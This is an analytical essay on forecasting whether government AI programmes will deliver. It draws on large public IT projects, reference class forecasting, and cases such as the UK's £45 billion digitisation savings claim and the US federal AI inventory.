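# Forecasting whether government AI programmes will deliver, from the record of large public IT projects

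## Large public IT projects, government AI and forecasting from past cases

Governments in many countries plan to use artificial intelligence (AI) to run public services with fewer people or for less money. The Dutch government announced one of the most ambitious plans on 26 October 2026. It intends to cut 25,000 civil service jobs, roughly 15% of the total, and save €3.5 billion a year from 2035, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). Police and defence are exempt, but some ministries and agencies could lose up to 60% of their posts. Eric van der Burg, the minister in charge, wants to make the cuts and savings by standardising IT systems and using other tools, including AI, as Darroch reported in *Van der Burg plans to use more AI* (2026). Canada's government will spend $1 billion on AI in its departments while shrinking the public service by 10% by 2029,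 as Pringle reported in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (2026).

The Dutch government's plan gives little basis for judging whether it will keep its promise to cut about 25,000 jobs, because the AI part isn't due until 2027, as Stan noted in *Dutch government jobs* (2026). The past is more useful. Central government grew from about 139,000 staff in 2021 to 168,000 in 2025, although every cabinet in those years also wanted to reduce the number, according to Dagblad010's *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen* (2026). Even if the new plan works in full, about 143,000 people will remain, more than in 2021. Van der Burg expects the main gain to come from simpler policy with fewer exceptions, so the government could meet or miss its target regardless of how well the AI works.

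Large public IT projects are the most useful past cases for forecasting whether government AI programmes will deliver, because most government AI is either another such system or built on top of one. Governments have bought and built big computer systems for more than half a century, and auditors and researchers have recorded the outcomes of many of them.

### From business case to benefits

There is no agreed threshold for calling a public IT project large, but the term usually means a project that costs tens of millions or more, takes several years and affects a service many people depend on, such as tax, pensions or hospital records. The stages of these projects have different names in different countries, but their order is much the same everywhere.

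When a pensions agency wants to replace a payment system from the 1980s, for example, officials first write a *business case*, which sets out what the new system would cost, when it would be ready and what the agency would gain. Ministers or the finance ministry then give their *approval* and release the money. The approved cost, date and scope become the baseline against which auditors later measure the project. Next the agency signs a *contract* with one or more suppliers, unless it has its own engineers. During the *build*, the engineers write or configure the software, connect it to other systems, move the old records across and test the result. In the *rollout*, staff and pensioners start to use the system, often one region or group at a time, until the agency can switch off the old one. The *benefits* come last, in the form of fewer clerks, fewer wrong payments and lower maintenance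 bills.

Two features of this sequence matter for forecasting. Officials make their estimates at the start, when they know least about the work. The benefits that justified the project come at the end, sometimes years after the ministers who approved it have moved on.

Agencies also run pilots, which are limited trials before a decision on wider use. A pilot can come before the full project is approved or between build and rollout. This matters much more for AI than for a pensions system, because so much government AI is still at the pilot stage. A forecaster can't directly infer whether a pilot will lead to an approved project from how often IT projects overrun after ministers approve them.

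### Four kinds of government AI

"Government AI" can mean a program that tidies up an official's emails or one that helps choose which families an inspector will visit. These projects have little in common, and a forecast that treats them alike will be wrong about both. Most government AI falls into four categories: assistants that agencies license for their staff, chatbots for the public, systems that score or decide cases, and AI built into replacements for the core systems that hold records and make payments.

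Many of the figures on government AI come from the United States, where federal agencies must report their AI uses every year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The 2025 inventory of these uses has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

**Licensed assistants for staff** are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, that officials use to draft, summarise and search. In September 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of the US government, agreed a deal with OpenAI for ChatGPT through 2028, as Will reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (2026). The price now depends on consumption, so forecasting the cost requires forecasting how much officials will use it. Licensed assistants need hardly any building,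 which is probably why this kind has spread furthest. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that over three quarters of the main federal agencies reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. At the Pentagon, the in-house AI platform GenAI.mil had more than two million users in a single week, as Graham reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). In June 2026, after a ten-month trial, the French government began giving a conversational assistant to all public sector workers.

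**Chatbots for the public** answer questions by text or voice. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, has an entry in the inventory for a "VoiceBot" to modernise its call centres. It is hard to say how common these chatbots are, because Government Executive lists chatbot services among the common uses in the American inventory without separating those that serve the public from those that serve staff.

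**Systems that score or decide cases** rank people, claims or reports, or settle them outright. The FBI has used machine learning to triage threats at its field offices, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The 445 entries that agencies label "high-impact", 12% of the inventory, are a poor count of these systems because the label leaves some out and includes other kinds of AI. It applies where AI is "the principal basis" for an outcome, a definition that Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop she found extremely narrow. The Justice Department dropped the FBI's triage work from the riskier category in 2025, while the veterans' VoiceBot, which doesn't score or decide cases, is in it.

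**AI built into the replacement of core systems** is the kind of programme most like a traditional large IT project, and it has the least public evidence. The Dutch plan partly fits here because Van der Burg wants standard IT systems across government as well as AI, but so far it is only an intention. FedScoop lists IT among the most common categories in the American inventory, but the published totals don't show which entries are part of a core replacement. Many agencies also have basic IT work left to do. The Straits Times reports that almost 10% of English health trusts had no electronic patient record in February 2025, and an AI tool that reads patient records is of little use where those records are on paper.

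### How much of it is in use

Reports differ on how fast the American inventory grew. Government Executive gives a rise of 105% in a year, from 1,757 entries, while Brookings gives 69%. The gap comes from the 2024 figure, which must be about 2,130 if Brookings' percentages are right.

Both rates are poor measures of how much officials' use of AI has grown. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the cause was a change in reporting, with no major change in actual use. Without NASA in either year, the 69% falls to about 50%. The count also ignores scale, so a laboratory tool and a chatbot available to 10,000 staff each count as one entry. The Pentagon doesn't have to report, so GenAI.mil and its two million users are missing.

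The evidence of real growth is better for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Its uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

The stage of each entry matters more to a forecaster than the total. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the entries that give a stage are pilots or have not reached deployment. FedScoop counted about 9% of the listed uses as already retired. If the two figures can be combined, only about three in ten entries are in full operation. This is consistent with Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), which reports that agencies have deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 uses, so the other half either have not reached a pilot or have already ended.

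Europe looks similar. Of nearly 1,500 public sector uses of AI collected by the European Commission, 58% are planned, in development or in pilot, according to the OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*. A database for Latin America and the Caribbean lists 70% of uses as implemented, but it is based on public information, and governments publicise uses they have launched more readily than those they are still testing.

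Most of these inventories list AI uses at a single point in time and don't track what happens to them afterwards. When the OECD tried to follow up AI uses from its own earlier publications, it found few updated reports on them. There is still no reliable figure for the share of government AI pilots that become working services, which is one reason to forecast from the longer record of ordinary IT projects.

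### The inside view and the outside view

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a school curriculum project in Israel. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, worked on it with a group of teachers and academics. Each member of the team wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. He answered that about 40% of them had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

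The first set of guesses is an **inside view**, a forecast from the project's own plan and details. The expert's second answer is an **outside view**, a forecast that starts from how similar past projects turned out. Those earlier teams are the reference class, and the 40% that gave up is a base rate, the share of a reference class that had a given outcome. The expert already knew how those teams had fared when he wrote down his first guess, but he hadn't thought to use that knowledge.

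Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this pattern in 1979 and named it the **planning fallacy**. People underestimate the cost, time and risk of their plans and overestimate the benefits, even when they know that similar plans went badly. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the error to neglect of "distributional information", meaning how outcomes were spread across comparable cases. A planner adds up the time for each step of a project, but most delays come from things that are not among those steps.

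One story is weak evidence, and the expert was working from memory. Experiments support the same conclusion, though they also suggest that a reminder only partly corrects overoptimism. Flyvbjerg describes new college students who expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. Researchers first asked a second group about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and that group's average rating was 20% lower but still too high. Reference class forecasting goes further than a reminder because it uses the spread of outcomes in the reference class to correct the project's estimate.

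The outside view in Kahneman's story was also incomplete. It was right about the date, but it covered only whether and when the team would finish, and nobody had asked how many finished curricula reached classrooms.

### Honest optimism and deliberate shading

Flyvbjerg argues from the evidence that bad data and crude methods don't explain why estimates are so consistently too low. If they did, some projects would come in well under the estimate and others well over, the average error would be near zero, and the errors would shrink as methods improved. In transport, where he had the most data, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast and roads 20.4% more, and cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years.

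Flyvbjerg offers two explanations instead. **Optimism bias** is a sincere tendency to expect lower costs, shorter times and larger benefits than experience supports. **Strategic misrepresentation** is deliberately skewing estimates to get a project approved, usually because other projects are competing for the same money. Flyvbjerg expects optimism bias to explain more where political pressure is low, and strategic misrepresentation to explain more where it is high. The pressure is plainly high for a national AI programme that a minister has publicly announced with promised savings.

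A record skewed towards overruns doesn't prove self-deception or lying, because the way projects are chosen can also produce it. Suppose ten agencies make honest estimates, some too high and some too low, and the finance ministry funds the three projects that look cheapest. The ministry will tend to pick projects whose estimates were too low, and those will overrun on average even though the ten estimates together had no bias.

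The outside view can correct for all of these without the forecaster choosing between them, as long as the new project has been through the same kind of selection as the old ones. But the remedies differ, because an honest optimist may well change an estimate after seeing the record, while an official who deliberately shaded the figures has a motive to argue that the record doesn't apply.

In the British government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans*, the technology ministry judges departments' digital and AI savings to be credible and deliverable in aggregate, provided that departments keep prioritising digital investment. This seems to be an inside view, based on officials' examination of the plans themselves. A forecaster taking the outside view would first ask how much departments had saved under similar earlier plans.

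How useful the record of past IT projects is for forecasting a government AI programme depends on the kind of AI. The usual objection to relying on that record is that AI is new. Flyvbjerg accepts that a reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the past. But he also observes that most projects are new only to the organisation that attempts them, and use technology that others know well. An agency that licenses ChatGPT in late 2026 is doing what many other agencies have already done. One that puts a language model inside a new pensions system is trying something with few precedents, but it still has to move the old records across and switch the old system off, which agencies have been doing for decades with very mixed results.

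## Deciding what counts as delivery

A minister and an auditor can disagree about whether the same IT project delivered, because the minister may judge it by whether it launched while the auditor looks at what it cost. A forecaster therefore has to define delivery before estimating its probability. "Will it deliver?" has a clear answer once the question specifies a date, a threshold and a named publication that will settle it. The question also needs a rule for what happens if that publication never appears, which may well happen when the forecast is about government savings.

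### Six tests

Six tests cover most of what people mean by delivery.

| Test | Evidence that settles it | Who publishes it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Actual cost divided by the estimate at final approval (the cost ratio) | The government, in yearly data on major projects; auditors, at irregular intervals |
| Date | The day the service opened, or the old system closed, against the approved date | The government, in the same yearly data; the agency, at launch |
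| Scope in use | Which of the approved functions, regions and groups are live | Auditors and the agency, rarely on a fixed schedule |
| Use by the intended people | The share of those people who use it regularly, a year or more after rollout | The agency, sometimes monthly; ministers, when legislators ask |
| Measured benefit | Costs, errors or waiting times, against a figure from before the project | Evaluators and auditors, usually a year or more after rollout, if at all |
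| No serious harm or forced withdrawal | Court rulings, regulators' orders, findings of inquiries | Courts, regulators and inquiries, at any time, sometimes many years later |

Cost is harder to use as a test than it looks because the records are often poor. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, told MPs that data on contracts and spending is "mixed at best" and that linking the two has been difficult, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Contract prices can't stand in for actual spending, because in 2023 British public bodies spent over 50% more with the firms that run IT for them than the contracts were worth, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025). Official figures can also be old. That review, published in January 2025, used data on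 major projects from March 2023.

A launch date is of little use in a forecasting question unless the question also states who must be able to use the service by then, since an agency can meet the date by opening the service to one town. The question also needs to state how much of the process must be digital. Pensioners can apply online for Pension Credit, a British benefit for those on low incomes, but caseworkers then retype the details into several legacy systems. That service would count as delivered if the test were whether people can apply online, but not if claims had to go through without retyping.

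To measure use, the forecaster should ask how often people use the system once the novelty has worn off. In a British trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 12 departments, adoption reached 83% in the first month and stayed at around 80%, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. That is high, but an adoption rate can include people who opened the tool only once.

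The harm test needs a definition that leaves little room for argument. A system could count as harmful if, within five years of launch, a court or regulator orders the agency to suspend it, or the agency withdraws it because of wrong decisions.

### Passing one test and failing another

A programme can pass some tests of delivery and fail others because different people control the results. The supplier and the project team have most influence over cost and date. Use depends on staff and the public, who may prefer the old way, and benefits depend on managers changing the work after the engineers have left. Kahneman's team, for example, finished a curriculum that schools rarely used. Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, arrived years late, yet the department's review counts it among the country's standout digital services. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting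 system, would have passed the test of use for two decades because branches had to run on it, but it also led to a miscarriage of justice that affected thousands of people, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026). People still dispute what the benefits of the NHS's national IT programme were worth.

Passing all six tests is much harder than passing any one of them. If a programme had a 70% chance on each test and the tests were independent, its chance of passing all six would be 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%. But a badly run project tends to fail several tests at once, so the true figure lies somewhere between 12% and 70%. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about a programme could still answer 70% and 25%, because one counts meeting the launch date as delivery and the other requires passing all six tests.

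### Time saved and money saved

The benefit test causes the most confusion, because people use "savings" to mean three different things: time that staff say they saved, time savings that somebody measured, and money cut from a budget.

The Copilot trial produced the best-known British example of the first. Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, a figure that appears to be self-reported. The government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), a guide for officials who write business cases, counts 20,000 users and equates their savings to a year's work by 1,130 people. Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, questioned the "curiously specific" figure in the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026). He presumed that it was self-reported and might not represent the time actually saved. His doubt is reasonable, because people answering such a survey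 have to guess how long a task would have taken without the tool, and they can easily forget the time they spent checking its output.

Measured time savings come from timing the work with and without the tool. In one experiment cited in the *Digital and Data Benefits framework*, people took an average of 17 minutes to write a business document with ChatGPT and 27 minutes without it. This is much better evidence, but only about that task. It doesn't show how much of an official's day is spent on such documents.

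Financial savings are the hardest to show. Saving an employee 26 minutes a day, about 6% of their working time, doesn't reduce their salary. An agency's budget falls only if it leaves posts unfilled, ends a contract or accepts less from the finance ministry. The government's guide tells officials to value saved time by multiplying it by average salaries, so a business case can show millions of pounds in benefits even when no budget will fall. A real cut in one area may also leave total spending unchanged. The guide reports that an AI system at the charity Citizens Advice Scotland reduced annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000, but also that advisers moved from the contact centre to front-line work, where the charity presumably still pays them.

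Saved time can still be worth having. If officials use it to clear a backlog, the forecaster should ask about the length of the backlog.

### The £45 billion claim

The British government's most prominent promise about digital technology mixes these kinds of saving. In January 2025 its technology department estimated, in the review of digital government, that "full potential digitisation" of public services could bring over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, or 4–7% of public spending. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called it "a £45bn jackpot", according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*.

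The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology divided the sum into three parts in *Electronic Government*, a written answer of 1 April 2025. Automating routine tasks would bring £36 billion, moving services online £4 billion and reducing fraud £6 billion, a total of £46 billion. Officials reached this total by scaling up an internal analysis of part of the public sector to the whole. The written answer mentions only the Civil Service as the part analysed, while Computer Weekly, reporting on a letter from the minister Feryal Clark, adds the NHS and the police.

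The £36 billion was also the lower of two estimates. The upper estimate, £72 billion, would raise the total from £46 billion to £82 billion. This probably explains the range of 4–7% of spending, since the two totals are in roughly the same ratio as 4 to 7.

The claim lacked most of what a forecaster would need. Its only timeframe was "the long term", and the government didn't yet know how much investment it would take. The department expected a "sizable proportion" of the benefits to be cash. Asked for a breakdown, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) replied on 14 May that the estimate included both cash and non-cash benefits and was meant to highlight "the value at stake". The review had presented the figure as a minimum, "over" £45 billion, but by June Clark (2025) was presenting it in *Digital Technology* as a maximum, "up to £45 billion".

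Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method behind the £45 billion figure was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess", Computer Weekly reported. She expected some easy gains, then many small ones that would each need a lot of people to save perhaps 1%. She doubted that anyone would ever be able to announce that the £45 billion had been achieved.

The Treasury did not commit itself to the £45 billion. Asked in April whether the official economic forecasts included it, Livermore (2025), in *Electronic Government*, called it a long-term potential benefit and left judgements on its fiscal effect to the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent forecaster. The Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets, then omitted the figure. Darren Jones, the Treasury minister in charge of spending, explained that it was "a long-term estimate of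 the potential benefits" (Jones (2025), in *Public Sector*). That is a fair answer, but it means the Treasury wasn't counting on £45 billion in any year for which it had set a budget.

A year later the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed "hype" among four barriers to digital government and gave the £45 billion as its example. It wrote that such projections damage the government's credibility, confuse and demoralise civil servants, and encourage them to expect rewards for over-optimism, which is an incentive for strategic misrepresentation. The committee also criticised the government's digital roadmap for having no overarching metrics to assess delivery. The lack of metrics is the more serious fault for forecasting, because anyone can score even an inflated target if it has a date and a measure. The committee asked for metrics and yearly progress reports from departments,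 according to Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026).

In its reply, the government agreed to produce an action plan on legacy systems by the end of 2026. But according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), it told the committee that it couldn't publish departments' annual spending on digital work because its financial systems don't allow it, and that it would consider improving this "over time". Without those figures, nobody outside government can work out savings net of cost.

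A newer official estimate is more useful because it separates cash from time. The April 2026 *Digital and Data Benefits framework* puts the potential of AI in the Civil Service at £6.3 billion a year, made up of £1.1 billion in lower costs and £5.2 billion in productivity. Officials had a language model rate how far current AI tools could do or assist with each task in 200,000 job descriptions. The estimate has at least one error, since the guide equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, or £1,000 an hour. It also covers less than the £45 billion estimate did, so the smaller number isn't a retraction. Cash is about 17% of the new total. At the same share, the cash part of the £45 billion would be roughly £8 billion a year, though the share may well be higher for fraud.

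### The claim as three questions

A forecaster could replace the £45 billion claim with these questions:

1. By 31 December 2029, will the Treasury or the National Audit Office, which audits central government, publish a figure showing that AI and automation cut the Civil Service's costs by at least £1.1 billion in 2028–29, compared with 2024–25?
2. By 31 December 2030, will either body publish an estimate that digitisation since January 2025 brought the public sector at least £4.5 billion of benefits in 2029–30, counting both cash and time?
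3. On 31 December 2028, will at least 75% of the central government services on GOV.UK's services page offer an online route, counted as in the January 2025 review?

The first threshold is the government's own estimate of cost reductions. The second is a tenth of the original claim. Missing the second threshold wouldn't refute a long-term estimate, but a tenth is a low bar after five years.

Anyone can answer the third question, on scope, by counting, but the question has to specify which list of services to use. The 2025 review found that 53% of about 780 services had an online route. The 2026 guide also gives 53%, but it starts from a list of more than 7,100 services and excludes the 68% that consist of a form to download and post. With those included, the share would be about 17%.

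Jones's answer includes a promise that every department will deliver at least 5% in "savings and efficiencies" by 2028–29. This seems easier to score because it has a date and a threshold, but a department could meet it by closing offices, so a forecaster wouldn't learn much about technology from the result.

The first two questions also can't be answered unless somebody publishes a figure. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told Parliament that government rules don't require it to publish savings estimates. The Institute for Government's *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* urges the chancellor to publish as much detail as the last government did. This may improve, because the government's *performance review of digital spend enabling strategic investment and innovation* includes a plan to help departments develop outcome metrics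 before the 2027 spending review.

The forecaster should therefore write down two probabilities. If the chance that either body publishes a figure is 40%, and the chance that a published figure meets the threshold is 30%, the probability of a "yes" is 12%. A "no" could mean that the savings fell short of the threshold or that neither body published a figure, and scoring only the 12% forecast would treat both cases the same.

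### When the baseline moves

Programmes that run for years rarely keep their original baseline. If ministers approve a system at £400 million, approve it again at £700 million, and it finally costs £720 million, it is 3% over the second budget but 80% over the first. The forecasting question should quote the original cost, date and scope and name the document they come from. Later resets may be justified, and they are useful as a warning, but they shouldn't change the question.

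Events outside a project can force a reset. The British programme to replace the emergency services' communications network lost its key supplier and its funding midway, so officials had to write a new business case, according to the department's review. Changes to deadlines attract less attention. In May 2026 the technology department told MPs that it had pushed back most of its deadlines for improving the use of AI in government from early 2026 to the autumn or later, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

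A question that names a department as its source should add "or its successor", because responsibilities can move between departments. Nandy and Reynolds (2026) told the committee that by September 2026 two other departments had taken over some of the technology department's responsibilities.

The same goes for the programme itself. If officials rename it, the question continues unchanged as long as the programme is meant to provide the same service. If they split it, the forecaster adds up the costs of the parts and counts the scope as delivered only when every part is live. If they merge it into something larger and the government no longer publishes its costs separately, the forecaster voids the cost question but keeps the ones about use and harm. Cancellation needs its own rule, because a project that ministers abandon after spending half its budget has a cost ratio of 0.5 and would pass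 a carelessly written cost test.

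## Choosing past projects to compare with

Reference class forecasting bases the forecast for a new project on how many completed projects passed the same test, such as a cost ratio below 1.5. The hard part is deciding which completed projects to count, because a different choice can give a very different forecast.

### The procedure

*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) describes how Hong Kong's government tried the method on its major roads. To choose the comparison projects, the team started with the 25 most recently completed road projects that had cost more than HK$100 million. It dropped those that began before 1993, when officials changed how they calculated contingencies, which left 18 with a usable early estimate.

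The team then compared each project's final cost with its early estimate, after removing inflation. Final costs ranged from 52% under the estimate to 68% over. Half of the projects went no more than about 13% over, and 80% went no more than 44% over. These two figures are the P50 and P80 *uplifts*, the percentages that officials should add to a new estimate if they want a 50% or an 80% chance of staying within the raised figure. If engineers estimate that a new road will cost HK$1 billion before contingencies, its P50 cost is HK$1.13 billion and its P80 cost is HK$1.44 billion. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the road will open at all, the forecaster uses the base rate instead of an uplift.

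The estimates from past projects have to come from the same planning stage as the new one, because early estimates are usually less accurate than late ones. The team therefore calculated separate uplifts for three planning stages.

This forecast assumes that the new project will do no better or worse than the old ones. Flyvbjerg and colleagues advise changing it only on strong evidence, since an adjustment can bring back the optimism the procedure was meant to remove. A record showing that earlier projects overran less when they shared a particular feature with the new one would be strong evidence, but a project manager's confidence is not.

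To test the class, the team removed each project in turn, recalculated the uplifts from the other 17 and checked whether they would have covered the one removed. The P50 uplift covered nine of the 18 and the P80 uplift covered 14. This is limited support for the class, because any member of a group has about an even chance of falling below the median of the rest. The check would reveal whether the figures depend heavily on one unusual project, but it can't show that the next road will resemble the last 18.

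A government with one big project usually wants the P80 figure, but a finance ministry that funds dozens can budget for the average overrun, as Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. The average is well above P50 when a few projects have very large overruns.

### Broad and narrow classes

Most projects in a broad class are unlike the new one, but narrowing the class to those that resemble it often leaves too few to give a stable figure. If agencies abandoned 40% of the projects in a class of 200, the underlying rate probably lies between about 33% and 47%. With ten projects, it could be anywhere from about 10% to 70%.

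In *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) tested the method on 52 real projects. They interviewed project managers to find out what makes two projects similar and settled on six properties. Forecasts became more accurate as they matched projects on more of these properties, but the reference classes shrank and the results became less reliable.

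Jørgensen and Sjøberg, in *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, recommend looking for past projects whose estimates were equally uncertain, for instance because the requirements were equally stable. These aren't always projects of the same type. For a new tax system with settled requirements, a hospital system whose requirements were also settled may be a better guide than an old tax system whose rules kept changing.

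A project also belongs to many classes at once, and each may give a different probability. This is known as the **reference class problem**. For example, a plan to put a language model into a new pensions system is a large public IT project, a legacy replacement, an AI project and one of the pensions agency's own projects. The blog post *The reference class problem and its implications for project management* (2010) argues that the method fails because of this problem. Narrowing the class doesn't solve it, because that can leave a class with only one member. One example, from the essay *Multitudinous outside views*, is the class of dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Qaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme.

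The critics are right that no rule identifies a single correct reference class. But the inside view has the same problem, because anyone who calls a plan realistic is also comparing it with something, usually without saying what. The more practical danger is that forecasters will try several classes and keep the one they like. They can guard against this by first gathering a large pool of projects and writing down the criteria for inclusion before they look at the outcomes.

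With enough data, a forecaster can also test the classes against each other. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) does this for companies, and treats a class as best if its forecast spread of sales comes closest to the actual spread. Companies report sales every year, but governments probably finish too few large IT projects for the same test to work.

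### Combining two classes

When a narrow class sits inside a broad one, the forecaster can combine them by treating the broad class as a fixed number of extra cases. In an invented example, 60% of large public IT projects kept their cost ratio below 1.5, but only three of eight replacements of payment systems did. If the forecaster counts the broad class as ten cases, six of them successes, the combined probability is (6 + 3) / (10 + 8), or 50%. With 30 successes among 80 replacements, the same calculation gives 40%, because the narrow class now supplies 80 of the 90 cases. The choice of ten is a judgement about how much the broad class has in common with the new project, so the forecaster should also try five and 20.

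Some classes overlap without one containing the other, such as legacy replacements and AI services. The forecaster can then take a weighted average of the probabilities from each class, giving more weight to the class that seems closer to the project. To forecast a range of costs, the forecaster has to average the probabilities at each cost before reading off the P80.

| Class | Chance of a cost ratio below 1.5 | Chance of a cost ratio below 2.0 |
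|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% |
| B | 50% | 70% |
| Both, equally weighted | 65% | 82.5% |

In this invented example the combined P80 is just under 2.0. If sensible weights give very different answers, the forecaster should report the range.

There is little evidence that combining a reference class with a model of the project itself helps. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, describes a study by Bordley in which the combination beat either method alone, but the study used simulated decisions. The review describes such hybrids as promising and recommends much wider testing.

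### Managers who think their project is unique

Some managers reject every comparison because they believe their project is unique. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) asked the managers of 219 completed IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore difficult to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost data, cost overruns were about five percentage points higher for each extra point on the scale. In the researchers' model, a project rated ten has a 37% risk of a cost overrun of 76% or more, compared with 1% for a project rated one. They found no link between the ratings and delays.

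Fifty-nine managers rated their project's uniqueness at seven or higher, but the researchers found a similar earlier or simultaneous project for every one. Of the 23 projects rated nine or ten, 18 were replacements of complex legacy systems, a kind of project organisations have been attempting for decades. One manager gave the top score to a standard warehouse package because it was the first in the Czech Republic, although his company already ran it at nearly 1,000 other sites.

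This is decent evidence that managers overrate how unusual their projects are, but weaker evidence that the belief causes overruns. The managers rated their projects after the work had finished, so some may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. The researchers accept in the working paper that they can't rule this out statistically, yet *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025), their magazine version, calls the bias the cause of the overruns. A project can also have a precedent and still be unusually hard. Only six of the 219 projects were in the public sector. So a claim of uniqueness is a poor reason to abandon the reference class, but it isn't yet a good reason to raise the forecast either.

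When a project really has no close match, Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest splitting it into parts that have one, such as migrating from the old system or setting up a test environment.

### A class for each kind of government AI

The four kinds of government AI need different classes. These are reasonable starting points, though each has a weakness.

| Kind of AI | Class to start from | What speaks against it |
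|---|---|---|
| Licensed assistants for staff | Earlier rollouts of licensed office software, plus other agencies' assistants | Charges that depend on use are harder to predict than fixed licences, and the assistants have a short record |
| Chatbots for the public | Earlier ways of contacting an agency, such as online forms, phone menus and scripted chatbots | Agencies have little reason to publicise the ones they closed, and a scripted system can't make up an answer |
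| Systems that score or decide cases | Earlier automated decisions in benefits and tax, with or without machine learning | Many of the best-documented cases are well documented because they went wrong |
| AI built into core systems | Public legacy replacements of similar cost, measured from final approval | Few of them contained any AI |

The right class of past projects also depends on which outcome is being forecast. For a licensed assistant, old software contracts may be a fair guide to cost but a poor guide to usage, which other agencies' assistants will predict better. Forecasting whether a pilot will become a full project requires a separate class of pilots, including those that agencies dropped.

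For systems that score or decide cases, the missing successes are a serious problem. A forecaster who collects ten scandals and no quiet successes will get a harm rate of 100%. Such a collection shows how these systems fail, but not how often. To get a rate, the forecaster needs a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as an official inventory from several years ago.

For AI programmes in core systems, forecasters can use the record of legacy replacements as a minimum estimate of the risk of overrun, unless AI makes the rest of the work much easier. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a Swedish official who took this approach in 2004. The official needed to know how far the cost of closing the country's nuclear plants might exceed the estimate, but hardly any country had closed one as planned. Consultants had put the risk below that of ordinary roads and railways, which made no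 sense for work with so few precedents. The official therefore used the transport figures as a minimum and planned to revise them later.

### Does the method work?

The largest real-world test of reference class forecasting comes from Britain, where the government made it mandatory for large projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 39 large transport projects approved after that date. Their costs overran by 5% on average, compared with 38% before the change.

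The comparison is rough. The departments no longer held the old records, so the 38% comes from a 2002 study of 50 large public procurement projects, while 35 of Park's 39 projects were roads. Park also left out cancelled projects. Adding an uplift to the budget reduces the overrun even if the final cost stays the same, so a smaller overrun doesn't mean a cheaper road.

Park's comparison with 68 American transport projects is more informative. American officials relied on computer simulations and set budgets that they expected to be enough 70% of the time, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them. British officials aimed for 50%, and 62% of their 39 projects stayed within budget, a difference that could easily be chance. But the British overruns varied more from project to project, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points against 27 for the American ones. The British method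 may have corrected the average without making forecasts for individual projects more precise.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference class forecasting with two common techniques, Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management, on a construction project. Monte Carlo simulation runs a plan many times with randomly varied costs and durations. Earned value management predicts the final cost from the progress and spending so far. Reference class forecasting gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and time, but only when the past projects in the class closely resembled the one being forecast.

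Other results are less favourable. Cantarelli and colleagues report that Fridgeirsson (2016) studied 110 Icelandic transport projects and saw no pressing reason to adopt the method, probably because the estimates were already good. Themsen (2019) followed a huge Danish public project and found that the method didn't improve its cost estimates. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

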